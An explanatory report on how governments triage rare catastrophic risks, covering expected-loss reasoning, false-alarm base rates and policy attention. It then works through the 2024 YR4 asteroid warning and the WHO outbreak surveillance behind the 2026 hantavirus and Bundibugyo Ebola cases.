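# How governments triage rare catastrophic risks, from asteroids and pandemics to AI

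## Rare catastrophes and the officials who must rank them

A tail risk is an event with a low probability and very large losses, such as an asteroid impact, a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. The name comes from statistics, where extreme outcomes lie in the thin far end, or tail, of a distribution. No government can prepare fully for all of these risks, and officials in security, health and emergency agencies also receive a steady supply of warnings, most of which come to nothing. They therefore practise triage, a term from emergency medicine, deciding how much attention and money each warning or known risk gets, and how soon.

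The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The Act's examples of threats include nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and accidental or deliberate dangers from new technologies. Neither definition includes a probability or a number of deaths, so an official cannot tell from the statute alone whether a particular threat qualifies.

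The Act also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of these risks and to report to Congress every ten years. The Secretary must work with sixteen groups of senior officials, from the president's national security adviser to the heads of NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the first assessment, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*.

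These bodies watch for different things. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy among US departments from the White House, look for matters that cut across departments or need the president's decision. Intelligence agencies follow the intentions and capabilities of foreign states and terrorist groups. Health departments watch for disease, and emergency managers for anything that could overwhelm local responders. Science agencies monitor physical hazards, with NASA tracking asteroids and the Geological Survey tracking earthquakes and volcanoes. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, trace part of this division to history. States built defence forces to resist invasion, and in the twentieth century they relied more on domestic security agencies to deal with organised crime, terrorism and espionage. Agencies built for these older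 threats are poorly suited to dangers from new technology or biology, and much of the expertise on those dangers sits outside government. Carson and Rogers, former members of Congress who campaigned for the 2022 Act, complained that each agency handled its own risks separately, with its own priorities and sense of urgency.

Triage covers two jobs. The first is judging single warnings as they arrive. When an astronomer finds an asteroid on a worrying orbit, a clinic reports an odd pneumonia, or a letter-writer claims to have a nuclear device, officials must decide, sometimes within hours, whether the threat is real. They worry mainly about false alarms and missed threats. The second job is ranking known risks in order to divide money, stockpiles and planning staff among them over several years. Planners need to compare a pandemic with a flood, for example, and they usually start by multiplying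 each risk's likelihood by the harm it would cause.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a region has a 10% chance each year of a flood that kills 100 people, and a 0.1% chance of an epidemic that kills one million. The flood's expected loss is 0.10 × 100, or 10 deaths a year. The epidemic's is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. On this measure the epidemic matters a hundred times as much, although someone who lives there for a decade has about a 65% chance of seeing such a flood and a 1% chance of seeing such an epidemic.

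The calculation gives planners a yearly figure to compare with a yearly budget. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, the American judge Richard Posner (2006) applied it to a tsunami like the one that struck the Indian Ocean in December 2004. If such a wave comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, the average toll is 2,500 deaths a year. Public education, sirens and better emergency response would be worth buying if they cut that toll substantially at moderate cost. Moving people away from the coast would work even better, but Posner expected it to cost too much in most places when compared with the expected yearly loss rather than the full toll of a single tsunami.

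In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a much-cited paper in risk analysis, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected, however, to "probability times consequence" because it equates a likely small loss with an unlikely huge one. They defined risk as a set of triplets, {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence. An analyst can order the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst end to get a curve that shows the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage. Expected loss is only the mean of that curve. Kaplan and Garrick also wanted a final category, "other", with its own probability, for scenarios nobody had thought of.

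Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, compare two communities to illustrate what average losses leave out. One loses 1% of its assets every year, and the other has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. Their expected losses are equal, but the first can carry on indefinitely, while the second may never recover from a total loss. Mamuji and Etkin also examined the hazard plans of all 50 US states and 13 Canadian provinces and territories, along with nine risk registers from other governments. They concluded that many emergency agencies systematically underestimate risk because their methods omit rare events, sort them into categories that are too coarse, or treat them as equivalent to frequent small ones.

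### Why officials depart from the arithmetic

If expected loss understates the harm of ruinous events, governments should spend more on them than that figure alone would justify. Posner thought governments generally give such events too little attention.

First, people dispute the probability. In the example above, the epidemic ranks high only because its yearly chance is put at 0.1%. If the chance were 0.001%, its expected loss would drop to 10 deaths, the same as the flood's, and there may be no record of comparable epidemics to settle which figure is right. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study for the Pentagon by a group of scientific advisers, examined this problem for mass-casualty terrorism and concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has not occurred. Experts can also struggle to agree. At a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies'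 *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky described an exchange on nuclear war in which two eminent computer scientists, Martin Hellman and Vinton Cerf, could agree only that the risk was too high.

Some official estimates are published without any derivation. A US commission on weapons of mass destruction judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that in more than 100 pages the commissioners never explained how they had reached that judgement, except to say that they had talked to many experts.

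Kaplan and Garrick took a probability to be a measure of someone's state of knowledge. They therefore answered people who reject probabilities for lack of data by arguing that scarce data is exactly when one is needed. This is a good argument for writing an estimate down, but it does little to make two departments agree on it. An official who would rather not spend the money can usually find a respectable lower estimate.

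Voters also rarely notice when prevention works, as when a flood defence holds or an outbreak never spreads. Neil Malhotra and Andrew Healy compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, from the 2035 Initiative, summarises later work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor that disputes part of this account. They found that voters care more about preparedness than legislators suppose. If so, some of the underspending comes from politicians' mistaken beliefs about voters, and until those beliefs change, politicians have much the same incentive to wait for the disaster.

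The length of a term in office also affects how officials rank rare catastrophes. After the Japanese earthquake of 2011, Posner gave the simple case of a politician who looks five years ahead and faces a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 1% (reprinted in The Dish's *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters*, 2011). There is a 95% chance that nothing happens in those five years, but the taxes or cuts that pay for protection begin at once. New Orleans is a real example. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) reports that the US Army Corps of Engineers had put the city's yearly chance of flooding at 0.33%, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years but 1.3% over a four-year term. The city flooded in 2005. Officials there had an estimate from their own engineers, so the lack of a probability cannot fully explain poor protection.

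Smaller countries have another reason to hold back when a risk crosses borders, as Posner noted in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*. They can hope that larger, richer countries will pay, and the richer countries may refuse in order not to encourage this reliance.

### False alarms

When real threats are rare, most of the warnings that officials flag can be false even if their check is accurate. This problem comes from the base rate, the share of warnings of a given kind that turn out to be real, rather than from budgets or elections. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings a year and one of them is real. Its staff have a check that catches 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The check flags about 50 of the 999 false warnings and has a 95% chance of flagging the real one. A flagged warning is therefore real with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95), or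 about 2%.

An official who hears that the check is "95% accurate" may well suppose that a flagged warning is 95% likely to be real. The gap arises because empty warnings are so numerous that even a small error rate among them swamps the single true case. Some changes to the check help far more than others:

| Check applied to 1,000 warnings, one of them real | Real threats caught per year | False alarms per year | Chance that a flagged warning is real |
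|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 0.95 | 50 | 2% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 1.00 | 50 | 2% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 0.95 | 5 | 16% |
| Two independent checks in a row, each 95% and 5% | 0.90 | 2.5 | 27% |

Catching every real threat would barely raise the chance that a flagged threat is real, but reducing false alarms would raise it much more. A second check of the same quality raises that chance to about 27%, though the two checks together miss nearly 10% of real threats instead of 5%. This is a reason to sort threats in stages, with a cheap screen first and slower, more expensive tests for whatever it flags. The 27% figure assumes that the two checks fail independently, but two teams of analysts who rely on the same informant will tend to make the same mistake.

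A 2% chance of a threat that could kill a million people amounts to an expected loss of some 20,000 lives, which easily justifies a cheap precaution. JASON made the tolerable number of false alarms depend on what an alarm sets off. One a month might be reasonable if a team just investigates further, but fewer are tolerable if each one leads to an evacuation. JASON took its example from Chinese earthquake forecasting. The authorities predicted the Haicheng earthquake in the 1970s but gave no warning of the one in 1976 that killed a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s, by JASON's account, more than thirty widely publicised warnings all proved wrong. The evacuations and lost business cost so much that the government demanded a higher scientific standard for predictions and introduced penalties for inaccurate ones.

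Each false alarm may also make officials slower to act on the next warning, an effect not included in the table. JASON warned that after a few excessive responses, public authorities stop taking alarms seriously, including those that may turn out to be true. It offered this as an observation rather than a measured effect.

### Limited attention in government

Even a sound estimate has to reach an official with the authority to act on it, and these officials have little time. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) builds a general theory of policymaking on this constraint. It argues that governments seldom lack information. Agencies, interest groups, think tanks and academics supply more than policymakers can absorb, so the harder task is winnowing, or setting aside the problems that can wait.

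The theory starts with individuals, who can keep only a few things in mind at once. They therefore take problems one at a time, and emotion strongly influences which comes next. A large organisation partly escapes this limit because thousands of specialists can each follow their own subject. But major policy changes need the president, Congress or the courts, which again take problems one at a time. While leaders work on the tax system, faults may build up in public health. By the time they turn to public health, it may need a large repair, and meanwhile something else is deteriorating. Jones and Baumgartner describe the result as delay followed by over-reaction. They call the overall pattern punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes in a burst.

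A stronger warning does not reliably get a risk higher priority. The same warning may lead to action when the agenda is light but not when it is crowded, and much depends on which party holds power and who campaigns on the issue. Leaders can also overreact to weak evidence. Jones and Baumgartner cite the US invasion of Iraq over supposed weapons of mass destruction as an example.

Jones and Baumgartner tested the theory on US congressional hearings, laws, budgets, news coverage and opinion polls from the end of the Second World War to the end of the century. They argued that if a government responded in proportion to the information it received, budget changes across all policy areas would form a bell curve. Actual budgets have more very small and very large changes than a bell curve would. The pattern is stronger in institutions where decisions need more approvals. In a review of the book,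 Johnson (2006) called the argument very persuasive. The theory predicts the shape of the whole distribution, but Jones and Baumgartner do not claim that it can forecast when a particular issue will get the government's attention.

Limited attention also makes it harder to compare risks, which officials must do to rank them. More Americans died in traffic accidents in the month after 11 September 2001 than in the attacks, yet Jones and Baumgartner expected most people to recoil from moving money from homeland security to road safety. They wrote that a political system absorbed in terrorism has trouble comparing the potential damage from terrorism with that from pandemic influenza. Officials may also have a motive for not looking for problems. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Projects in Development* describes a "paradox of search" from the two scholars' later work: policymakers who don't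 look for problems will miss some that need attention, but a thorough search will almost certainly turn up new ones, each of which could become a reason for another government programme.

Jones and Baumgartner were fairly hopeful about the long run, because leaders can learn from elections and public complaints where policy is failing and have a chance to correct it. Tail risks provide much less of this feedback. People complain about a badly run benefits office within weeks, but a poor plan for a once-in-a-century epidemic can go unused for decades.

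## Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the published thresholds for acting

In January 2025 astronomers warned the United Nations that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It was the first such warning they had issued outside an exercise. The asteroid is about 60 metres across, large enough to cause local or regional devastation. They gave the all-clear 26 days later. Throughout, they followed rules they had published eight years earlier.

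### Screening new asteroids

Survey telescopes photograph wide areas of the sky and report moving objects to the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the world's clearing house for such measurements. The Center lists unconfirmed objects on a public page, and other observatories then check them using telescopes with a narrower view. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, NASA's review of the case, reports that software now assigns the official designation to about half of new discoveries without human help (Borzych, 2025).

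Three centres then calculate whether the object could hit Earth in the next hundred years. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) in California runs a system called Sentry, the European Space Agency (ESA) runs Aegis, and an Italian group runs NEODyS. The centres use the same telescope measurements but separate methods, and they compare results before publishing anything alarming.

Astronomers summarise the result on the Torino scale, which combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do and runs from 0 to 10. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1, and most drop back to 0 after a few more observations. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of localised destruction. Under the scale, a level 3 asteroid merits attention from officials and the public if the encounter is less than ten years away.

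The Torino scale doesn't oblige anyone to act. For that, two groups set up in 2014 on a UN recommendation have separate thresholds. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together observatories and orbit specialists, with NASA as coordinator. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of space agencies, with ESA in the chair, and advises on missions to study or deflect an asteroid. Their thresholds first appeared in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017):

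| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 m | No limit |
| Planning begins for emergency measures on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

The groups chose these figures by judgement rather than by calculating expected losses. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* describes the 1% level as a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late, and as one that governments and ordinary people can understand. The 10-metre limit reflects the fact that most larger objects could have effects that reach the ground. The 20-metre limit is based on the Chelyabinsk event of 2013, when an object about that size exploded over Russia and injured more than 1,500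 people. Planning on the ground starts at 10% because specialists can then work out a useful risk corridor, the strip of Earth's surface along which the object might land. Planning for space missions starts at a lower probability and much further ahead because the missions can take decades to prepare.

An asteroid's size is hard to determine because a telescope usually shows only a point of light, and a large dark asteroid can look the same as a small bright one. For the 50-metre limit, the groups assumed a very dark surface to avoid underestimating the object's size.

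### From discovery to the all-clear

A NASA-funded survey station in Chile found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon, and it was receding and growing fainter. The three centres first put the chance of an impact in 2032 at about 0.05%. Their estimates differed by less than 20%, but the asteroid was so close to the boundary between Torino levels 0 and 1 that the European and Italian systems rated it 1 while NASA's rated it 0. New observations settled the rating at 1, and on 31 December CNEOS alerted NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office.

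The chance of impact then rose, although most specialists would have expected it to fall. CNEOS put it at 0.55% on 21 January, and on 27 January all three centres agreed that it had passed 1%. This raised 2024 YR4 to level 3 on the Torino scale, the highest rating since the much larger asteroid Apophis in 2004. Wildfires had forced the CNEOS staff to evacuate and shut down their laboratory's servers. Davide Farnocchia, a CNEOS orbit specialist, kept working from his home in Idaho, and the European centres continued their own calculations.

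Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, also coordinated IAWN, so she sent both the American and the international notices:

| Date | Recipients | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2025 | Acting head of NASA's planetary science division | Low chance of impact, which could reach 1% within weeks |
| 28 January | NASA's leaders, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the White House science office, the Space Force and the State Department | 1.2% chance of impact |
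| 29 January | Other US bodies, including the White House budget office, Space Command and the nuclear security agency | The same notice |
| 29 January | SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs | 1.3% chance of impact, with size, date and possible regions |
| 30 January | UN member states, through a circular from the UN office | IAWN's notice |
| 24 February | The bodies that had received the earlier notices | 0.004% chance, no significant threat for a century |

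IAWN's notice to the UN, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave a size of 40 to 90 metres and warned of blast damage up to 50 km from the impact site. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. On 4 February IAWN (2025) decided that it would notify the UN again if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in April.

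On 18 February, estimates of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1% from NASA, 2.8% from ESA and 2.3% from the Italian group. Two nights later, new observations lowered the estimate to 0.28%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%, or about one in 26,000.

A possible impact on the Moon took another year to rule out. Its probability rose to 1% as the chance of hitting Earth fell, then to 3.8% in the spring and 4.3% in June 2025, after a measurement by the James Webb Space Telescope, by then the only telescope that could see the asteroid. Astronomers used Webb again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and on 5 March NASA (2026) ruled out the impact. It now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km from the lunar surface. IAWN issued no formal notice about the Moon. According to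 IAWN's *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee*, the committee concluded in early 2026 that IAWN need not issue notices for impacts anywhere other than Earth, but left open the possibility of a higher-level notice if people were in danger.

### Why the chance rose before it fell

The asteroid stayed on the same path throughout. The probability changed because astronomers learned more about where that path led.

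Small errors in the early measurements grow over eight years, so the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the encounter form a long, thin line. Suppose the line is 1.3 million km long and Earth, about 12,700 km wide, lies on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 12,700 / 1,300,000, or about 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 12,700 / 410,000, or about 3%, because Earth now takes up a larger share of the possible positions. When further observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero.

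By the same arithmetic, the first estimate of 0.05% would give a line about 25 million km long. The probability of an impact on the Moon also rose while the Moon remained within the asteroid's range of possible positions, then vanished once Webb's data excluded it.

The real calculation also depends on where Earth lies on the line, because positions near the middle are more likely than those at the ends. It must allow for the line's width and the possibility that the line crosses Earth off-centre. Earth's gravity also pulls in some objects that would otherwise miss. It would speed up 2024 YR4 from 13 to 17 km per second, making the effective target about 17/13 times as wide, or 16,600 km. With the 410,000 km line, that correction alone would raise the estimate from 3% to 4%.

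Specialists knew that the impact probability might rise. On 22 January Paul Chodas, the director of CNEOS, told colleagues that it could reach 4% or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". IAWN's first notice said it could reach a couple of tens of percent, though a fall below 1% was more likely. Farnocchia also simulated future observations to estimate how far the probability might rise or fall, and NASA's planetary defence office used these forecasts when advising the agency's leaders.

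### Why this triage was orderly

Astronomers sort asteroids in stages, which helps limit false alarms. Of the roughly 3,000 objects found each year, only two or three reach level 1 on the Torino scale. Only two have reached level 3 or higher in 25 years, and only 2024 YR4 has led to an IAWN warning. Each stage brings new measurements, often from better telescopes, so later checks add information.

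The physics is also well understood. Japan's space agency ran its own software and got similar, slightly lower probabilities. Nobody was trying to deceive the astronomers, and observing an asteroid does not change its course. At least 63 telescopes and other instruments contributed more than 500 published observations, and analysts could discard measurements that relied on outdated star catalogues or seemed biased. A false alarm took up little more than telescope and staff time, since nobody had to evacuate a city.

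Eight years of warning made it reasonable to wait for more data, but left less room for delay than it seems. Astronomers expected to be unable to see the asteroid from the ground between spring 2025 and June 2028. If the chance of impact had stayed at several percent, governments would have had to decide whether to build a spacecraft, with little prospect of better information for three years. A NASA team led by Brent Barbee found that a mission launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027, but Barbee said no one could prepare one that fast with current technology.

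### Criticism of the thresholds and the messages

SMPAG did not strictly follow its own threshold. The impact probability had passed 1%, and the best estimate of the asteroid's size was above 50 metres, although the estimated range began at 40. On 31 January SMPAG acknowledged its threshold but concluded that it was too early for immediate action. On 5 February it again called mission recommendations premature and said it would revisit them at the end of the viewing period, or sooner if the threat grew.

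The members treated the threshold as guidance, and Borzych thought waiting was sensible. Past exercises had started planning a response at Torino 1, which he thought premature, so he recommended changing the exercises and the guidance behind them. Barbee worried about the opposite case, in which a larger object fades from view with a 10% chance of impact and each month of delay matters. Both concerns are reasonable, and a single probability threshold cannot settle them, because how long officials can wait also depends on when better data will arrive and how long a spacecraft takes to build.

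An action threshold is a level, set in advance, that triggers a required action. IAWN's 1% rule worked that way, but SMPAG's rule led to a meeting at which members could decide to wait. Waiting did no harm in 2025 because decisive data were only weeks away, but the same discretion could allow a harmful delay when the data will take longer to arrive. Advocates of action thresholds for AI must also choose between a binding rule and one that only prompts discussion.

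Other criticism concerns alerts below the 1% level. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance far more precisely than an ordinary telescope, but only while the object is close. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December, when analysts were just confirming its Torino 1 rating and the radar's operators were away for the holidays. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020. Farnocchia estimated that Arecibo could have determined the asteroid's position by 2 January as precisely as other telescopes did by the following May. Had it done so, the public might never have heard of a 3% chance of impact.

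Alerting radar teams earlier would also lead them to observe more objects that turn out to be harmless. NASA and IAWN began testing automatic alerts in April 2025 on another asteroid, 2025 FA22, which reached level 1 on the Torino scale and dropped back to 0 within days.

Borzych interviewed 36 specialists, reviewed some 900 emails, and judged the public messaging generally successful. This was an internal review. He was working in NASA's planetary defence office at the time, and its leaders had commissioned the work. He also recorded several problems. NASA made few early statements because it did not want to overdramatise a risk that would probably disappear. ESA published more, and earlier, and a few news outlets concluded that NASA was not engaged. Reporters kept asking why the probability was changing.

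NASA asked other organisations not to publish maps of the risk corridor, arguing that the estimates had large errors. An amateur posted a fairly accurate map anyway. A newspaper then redrew the corridor across countries that had not been on it, and smaller papers copied the mistake. CNEOS has suggested approving basic facts in advance, such as the current probability and Torino level, so that NASA can publish them without waiting for senior officials. SMPAG's guidelines on communicating a credible threat were still unfinished in October 2025, according to the *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

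### More discoveries, few staff

By that meeting, astronomers had observed almost 45,000 near-Earth asteroids, and the Minor Planet Center was preparing for ten times as much data by 2028. Much of it will come from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy fund mainly for astrophysics. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope built to find asteroids, no earlier than September 2027. In October 2025, ESA told IAWN (2025) that it expected its wide-field Flyeye telescope to be fully commissioned in mid-to-late 2026. ESA also hopes to launch an infrared space telescope, NEOMIR, in the 2030s.

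Specialists disagree about how the new telescopes will affect the number of warnings. Their forecasts for Torino 1 cases range from several a year to one a month, because the telescopes will find more worrying objects but may also help rule them out as threats faster. NEO Surveyor would probably have spotted 2024 YR4 a month or two earlier, according to CNEOS.

Staffing has not kept pace with the planned telescopes. The Minor Planet Center has too few people to operate around the clock, and few specialists anywhere can do the most precise orbit calculations. Borzych recommended more staff for NASA's planetary defence office, where a very small group monitors these cases and coordinates the response.

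## How health agencies sift reports of new outbreaks

An outbreak can double in size while officials check whether it exists, whereas astronomers could wait for better data on the asteroid 2024 YR4 because the delay did not change its path. The first evidence of an outbreak is often a rumour or a local news story, and the government best placed to confirm it may fear losing trade and tourism.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, relies partly on event-based surveillance. Its staff search news, social media and informal reports for signs of an outbreak, in addition to using the routine case counts that clinics and laboratories send in. The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind almost every country, let WHO act on unofficial reports without waiting for a government to report an outbreak.

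### From raw signal to verified event

WHO and national agencies use software called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) to collect online reports from around the world. According to EIOS, South Korea's disease agency screened nearly 100,000 media articles between June and October 2023 and detected 425 events, most often dengue fever and mpox.

WHO's own analysts work on a larger scale. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) gives the number of signals left at each stage. The table sets a week in August 2026 beside one in June, when WHO screened slightly more:

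| Stage | 15–21 June 2026 | 17–23 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals screened | 666,000 | 604,275 |
| Signals that met the threshold for closer assessment | 36 | 31 |
| Signals left after analysts removed duplicates | 33 | 30 |
| Signals escalated for operational attention | 23 | 21 |
| New events verified | 4 | 2 |

In August about one in 19,500 raw signals passed the first cut, and about two-thirds of those went on to operational staff. Most of the rest were presumably repeat coverage or unrelated news, but WHO does not publish a breakdown of what it drops. Some weeks are much quieter, such as 29 June to 5 July, when only 14 signals passed the first cut and WHO escalated eight. Events verified in a given week may come from an earlier week's signals, because a country may take more than a week to confirm a report.

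The search covers more than infectious disease. Along with measles and cholera, the June signals included a missing radioactive source, contaminated infant formula and a mass death of seals from bird flu.

*How a little-known virus on a cruise ship* (2026), a press release from WHO's European office, reports that WHO experts screened 224,000 pieces of information in 2025 and identified 116 major events, 70 of which needed an immediate response. The release does not state the scope of these figures. WHO screened more than twice as many signals in a single week of 2026, so the two counts must use different definitions or cover different regions.

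Once analysts have a credible signal, WHO asks the country whether the report is true. Under the regulations, the government must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours. WHO then makes an initial risk assessment of every verified event. Since 2016, it has also had a formal method for a more detailed "rapid risk assessment" of events that may need its operational support, according to WHO's *Alert and response* (2026). It warns governments through a secure website and the public through bulletins called Disease Outbreak News. If a country needs help, WHO can send specialists, protective equipment and sampling kits.

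### The four questions in Annex 2

Countries must also report serious events on their own initiative. Health ministries use the decision instrument in Annex 2 of the regulations to determine when to do so. A single case of smallpox, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notification. For Ebola, cholera and several other diseases, and for any event of unknown cause that might concern other countries, officials work through four questions. If they answer yes to at least two, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

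On 2 May 2026 the UK notified WHO of a cluster of severe respiratory illness on the *MV Hondius*, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship that had left Argentina a month earlier. The same day, a laboratory in South Africa found that one patient had a hantavirus, a type of virus that people usually catch from rodents. The facts in WHO (2026) allow the four questions to be worked through as follows:

| Question in Annex 2 | Situation on 2 May 2026 | Answer |
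|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | At least two people had died and another was critically ill | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Nobody had documented an outbreak of this virus on a ship before | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | People of 23 nationalities were on board, and a sick passenger had flown to Johannesburg | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Some countries might have imposed them, though WHO advised against it | Unclear |

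Any two of the three clear answers would have been enough. Unlike the asteroid thresholds, the instrument contains no probabilities or sizes, and officials can apply it before they have a diagnosis. They can therefore use it quickly when evidence is poor, but each ministry has to decide what counts as "serious" or "significant".

After the notification, WHO alerted 12 countries whose nationals had left the ship at Saint Helena, which led to the discovery of a case in Zurich on 6 May. By late June WHO had counted 13 cases and three deaths, all among passengers and crew. The delay came before the notification. The first passenger had died three weeks earlier, on 11 April, and nobody had tested him for any infection.

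### Emergency levels and the US withdrawal

After a notification, WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The regulations reserve this for extraordinary events that endanger other countries through their spread and may need a coordinated response. Until 2025 it was the only formal level of alarm.

Amendments that countries adopted in June 2024 and that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". It applies to an international emergency from a communicable disease that has spread widely within and between countries, is overwhelming health systems, and is causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of these effects is enough, so the director-general can declare a pandemic emergency before a pandemic is under way. The event must also need a stronger international response involving more than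 health ministries.

The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had told its staff to stop working with WHO a year before the withdrawal. The regulations bind WHO's members, but other countries have to opt in.

Event-based surveillance can partly make up for the loss, because WHO's software can still find an outbreak report in an American newspaper. Verification is harder to replace, because it requires a government to confirm the report and share its data. The United States may also lose information from WHO, which opens its secure website only to countries that are party to the regulations. Both effects are hard to measure. WHO's weekly counts do not list who supplied each signal, so nobody can use them to tell how many American reports are missing.

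### The 2026 Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers there had died within four days. Officials could already have answered yes to the first two questions in Annex 2.

The provincial laboratory then tested 20 samples for Ebola, and all were negative. The illness was a form of Ebola disease, but it was caused by the rarer Bundibugyo virus, which the laboratory's standard test cannot detect (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026, *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*). The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May, and the government declared an outbreak that day. By then health workers had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

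WHO (2026) described a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and the laboratory result, although the dates it gives are about three weeks apart. It suggested that health workers had been slow to suspect Ebola, partly because common infections cause similar symptoms. Later estimates put the start of the outbreak earlier. Think Global Health (2026) reported that CDC had put the first case at around 1 April, while the Red Cross believed that three of its workers had caught the virus in late March. By August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting that the outbreak had begun months before it was declared.

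BEACON, an event-based surveillance programme that Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann work with, picked up four other worrying reports in the region in March and April. In Burundi, near the Congolese border, 35 people fell ill and five died, and tests for more than 200 pathogens found nothing. Three suspected cases in South Sudan tested negative for Ebola and several similar diseases. A patient in the Congolese province of Kasaï died after vomiting blood, and an Ebola test was reportedly negative. Officials never published the laboratory results for a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu.

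Bhadelia and colleagues were concerned about what happens after a negative test. They did not claim that these illnesses belonged to the same outbreak, and Kasaï is far from the other places. Investigators had looked into each report, but nobody had publicly established a cause. Unexplained clusters are common in the region, and Bhadelia and colleagues argued that the one in Mongbwalu differed only in that its cases kept increasing. A second check normally helps weed out false alarms, but this one could not detect the real threat.

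By 11 November, WHO had recorded 11,197 confirmed cases and 5,471 deaths in Congo. Late detection cannot explain all of them, because conflict also restricted the movement of surveillance teams and there was no licensed vaccine or specific treatment for this virus. In August, 60% to 70% of new cases were still among people health workers had not been monitoring as contacts.

Uganda acted on the same virus much sooner. A 59-year-old Congolese man went to a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May. That day a community leader alerted the head of Uganda's health services. Laboratory staff confirmed the virus on 15 May. The health ministry declared an outbreak within hours and appointed an incident commander. By 16 May the ministry had finished the main early steps, including an investigation, infection control and public warnings.

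*Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) compares Uganda's handling of the outbreak with the 7-1-7 target, under which countries should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the responsible authorities within one, and complete the early response within another seven. Uganda took six days to detect the outbreak, counting from 8 May, when its earliest known case crossed the border. Notification took less than a day, and the early response took two days. By 8 July the country had 20 confirmed cases, only five of them from transmission inside Uganda.

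Uganda had the advantage of informal advance notice of the suspected cases in Congo and almost two decades of experience with related viruses. Even so, four days passed between the hospital taking a sample from the patient on 11 May and the laboratory confirming the infection. The review came largely from the ministry whose work it assessed, and Kayiwa and colleagues acknowledged that participants might have given overly favourable answers.

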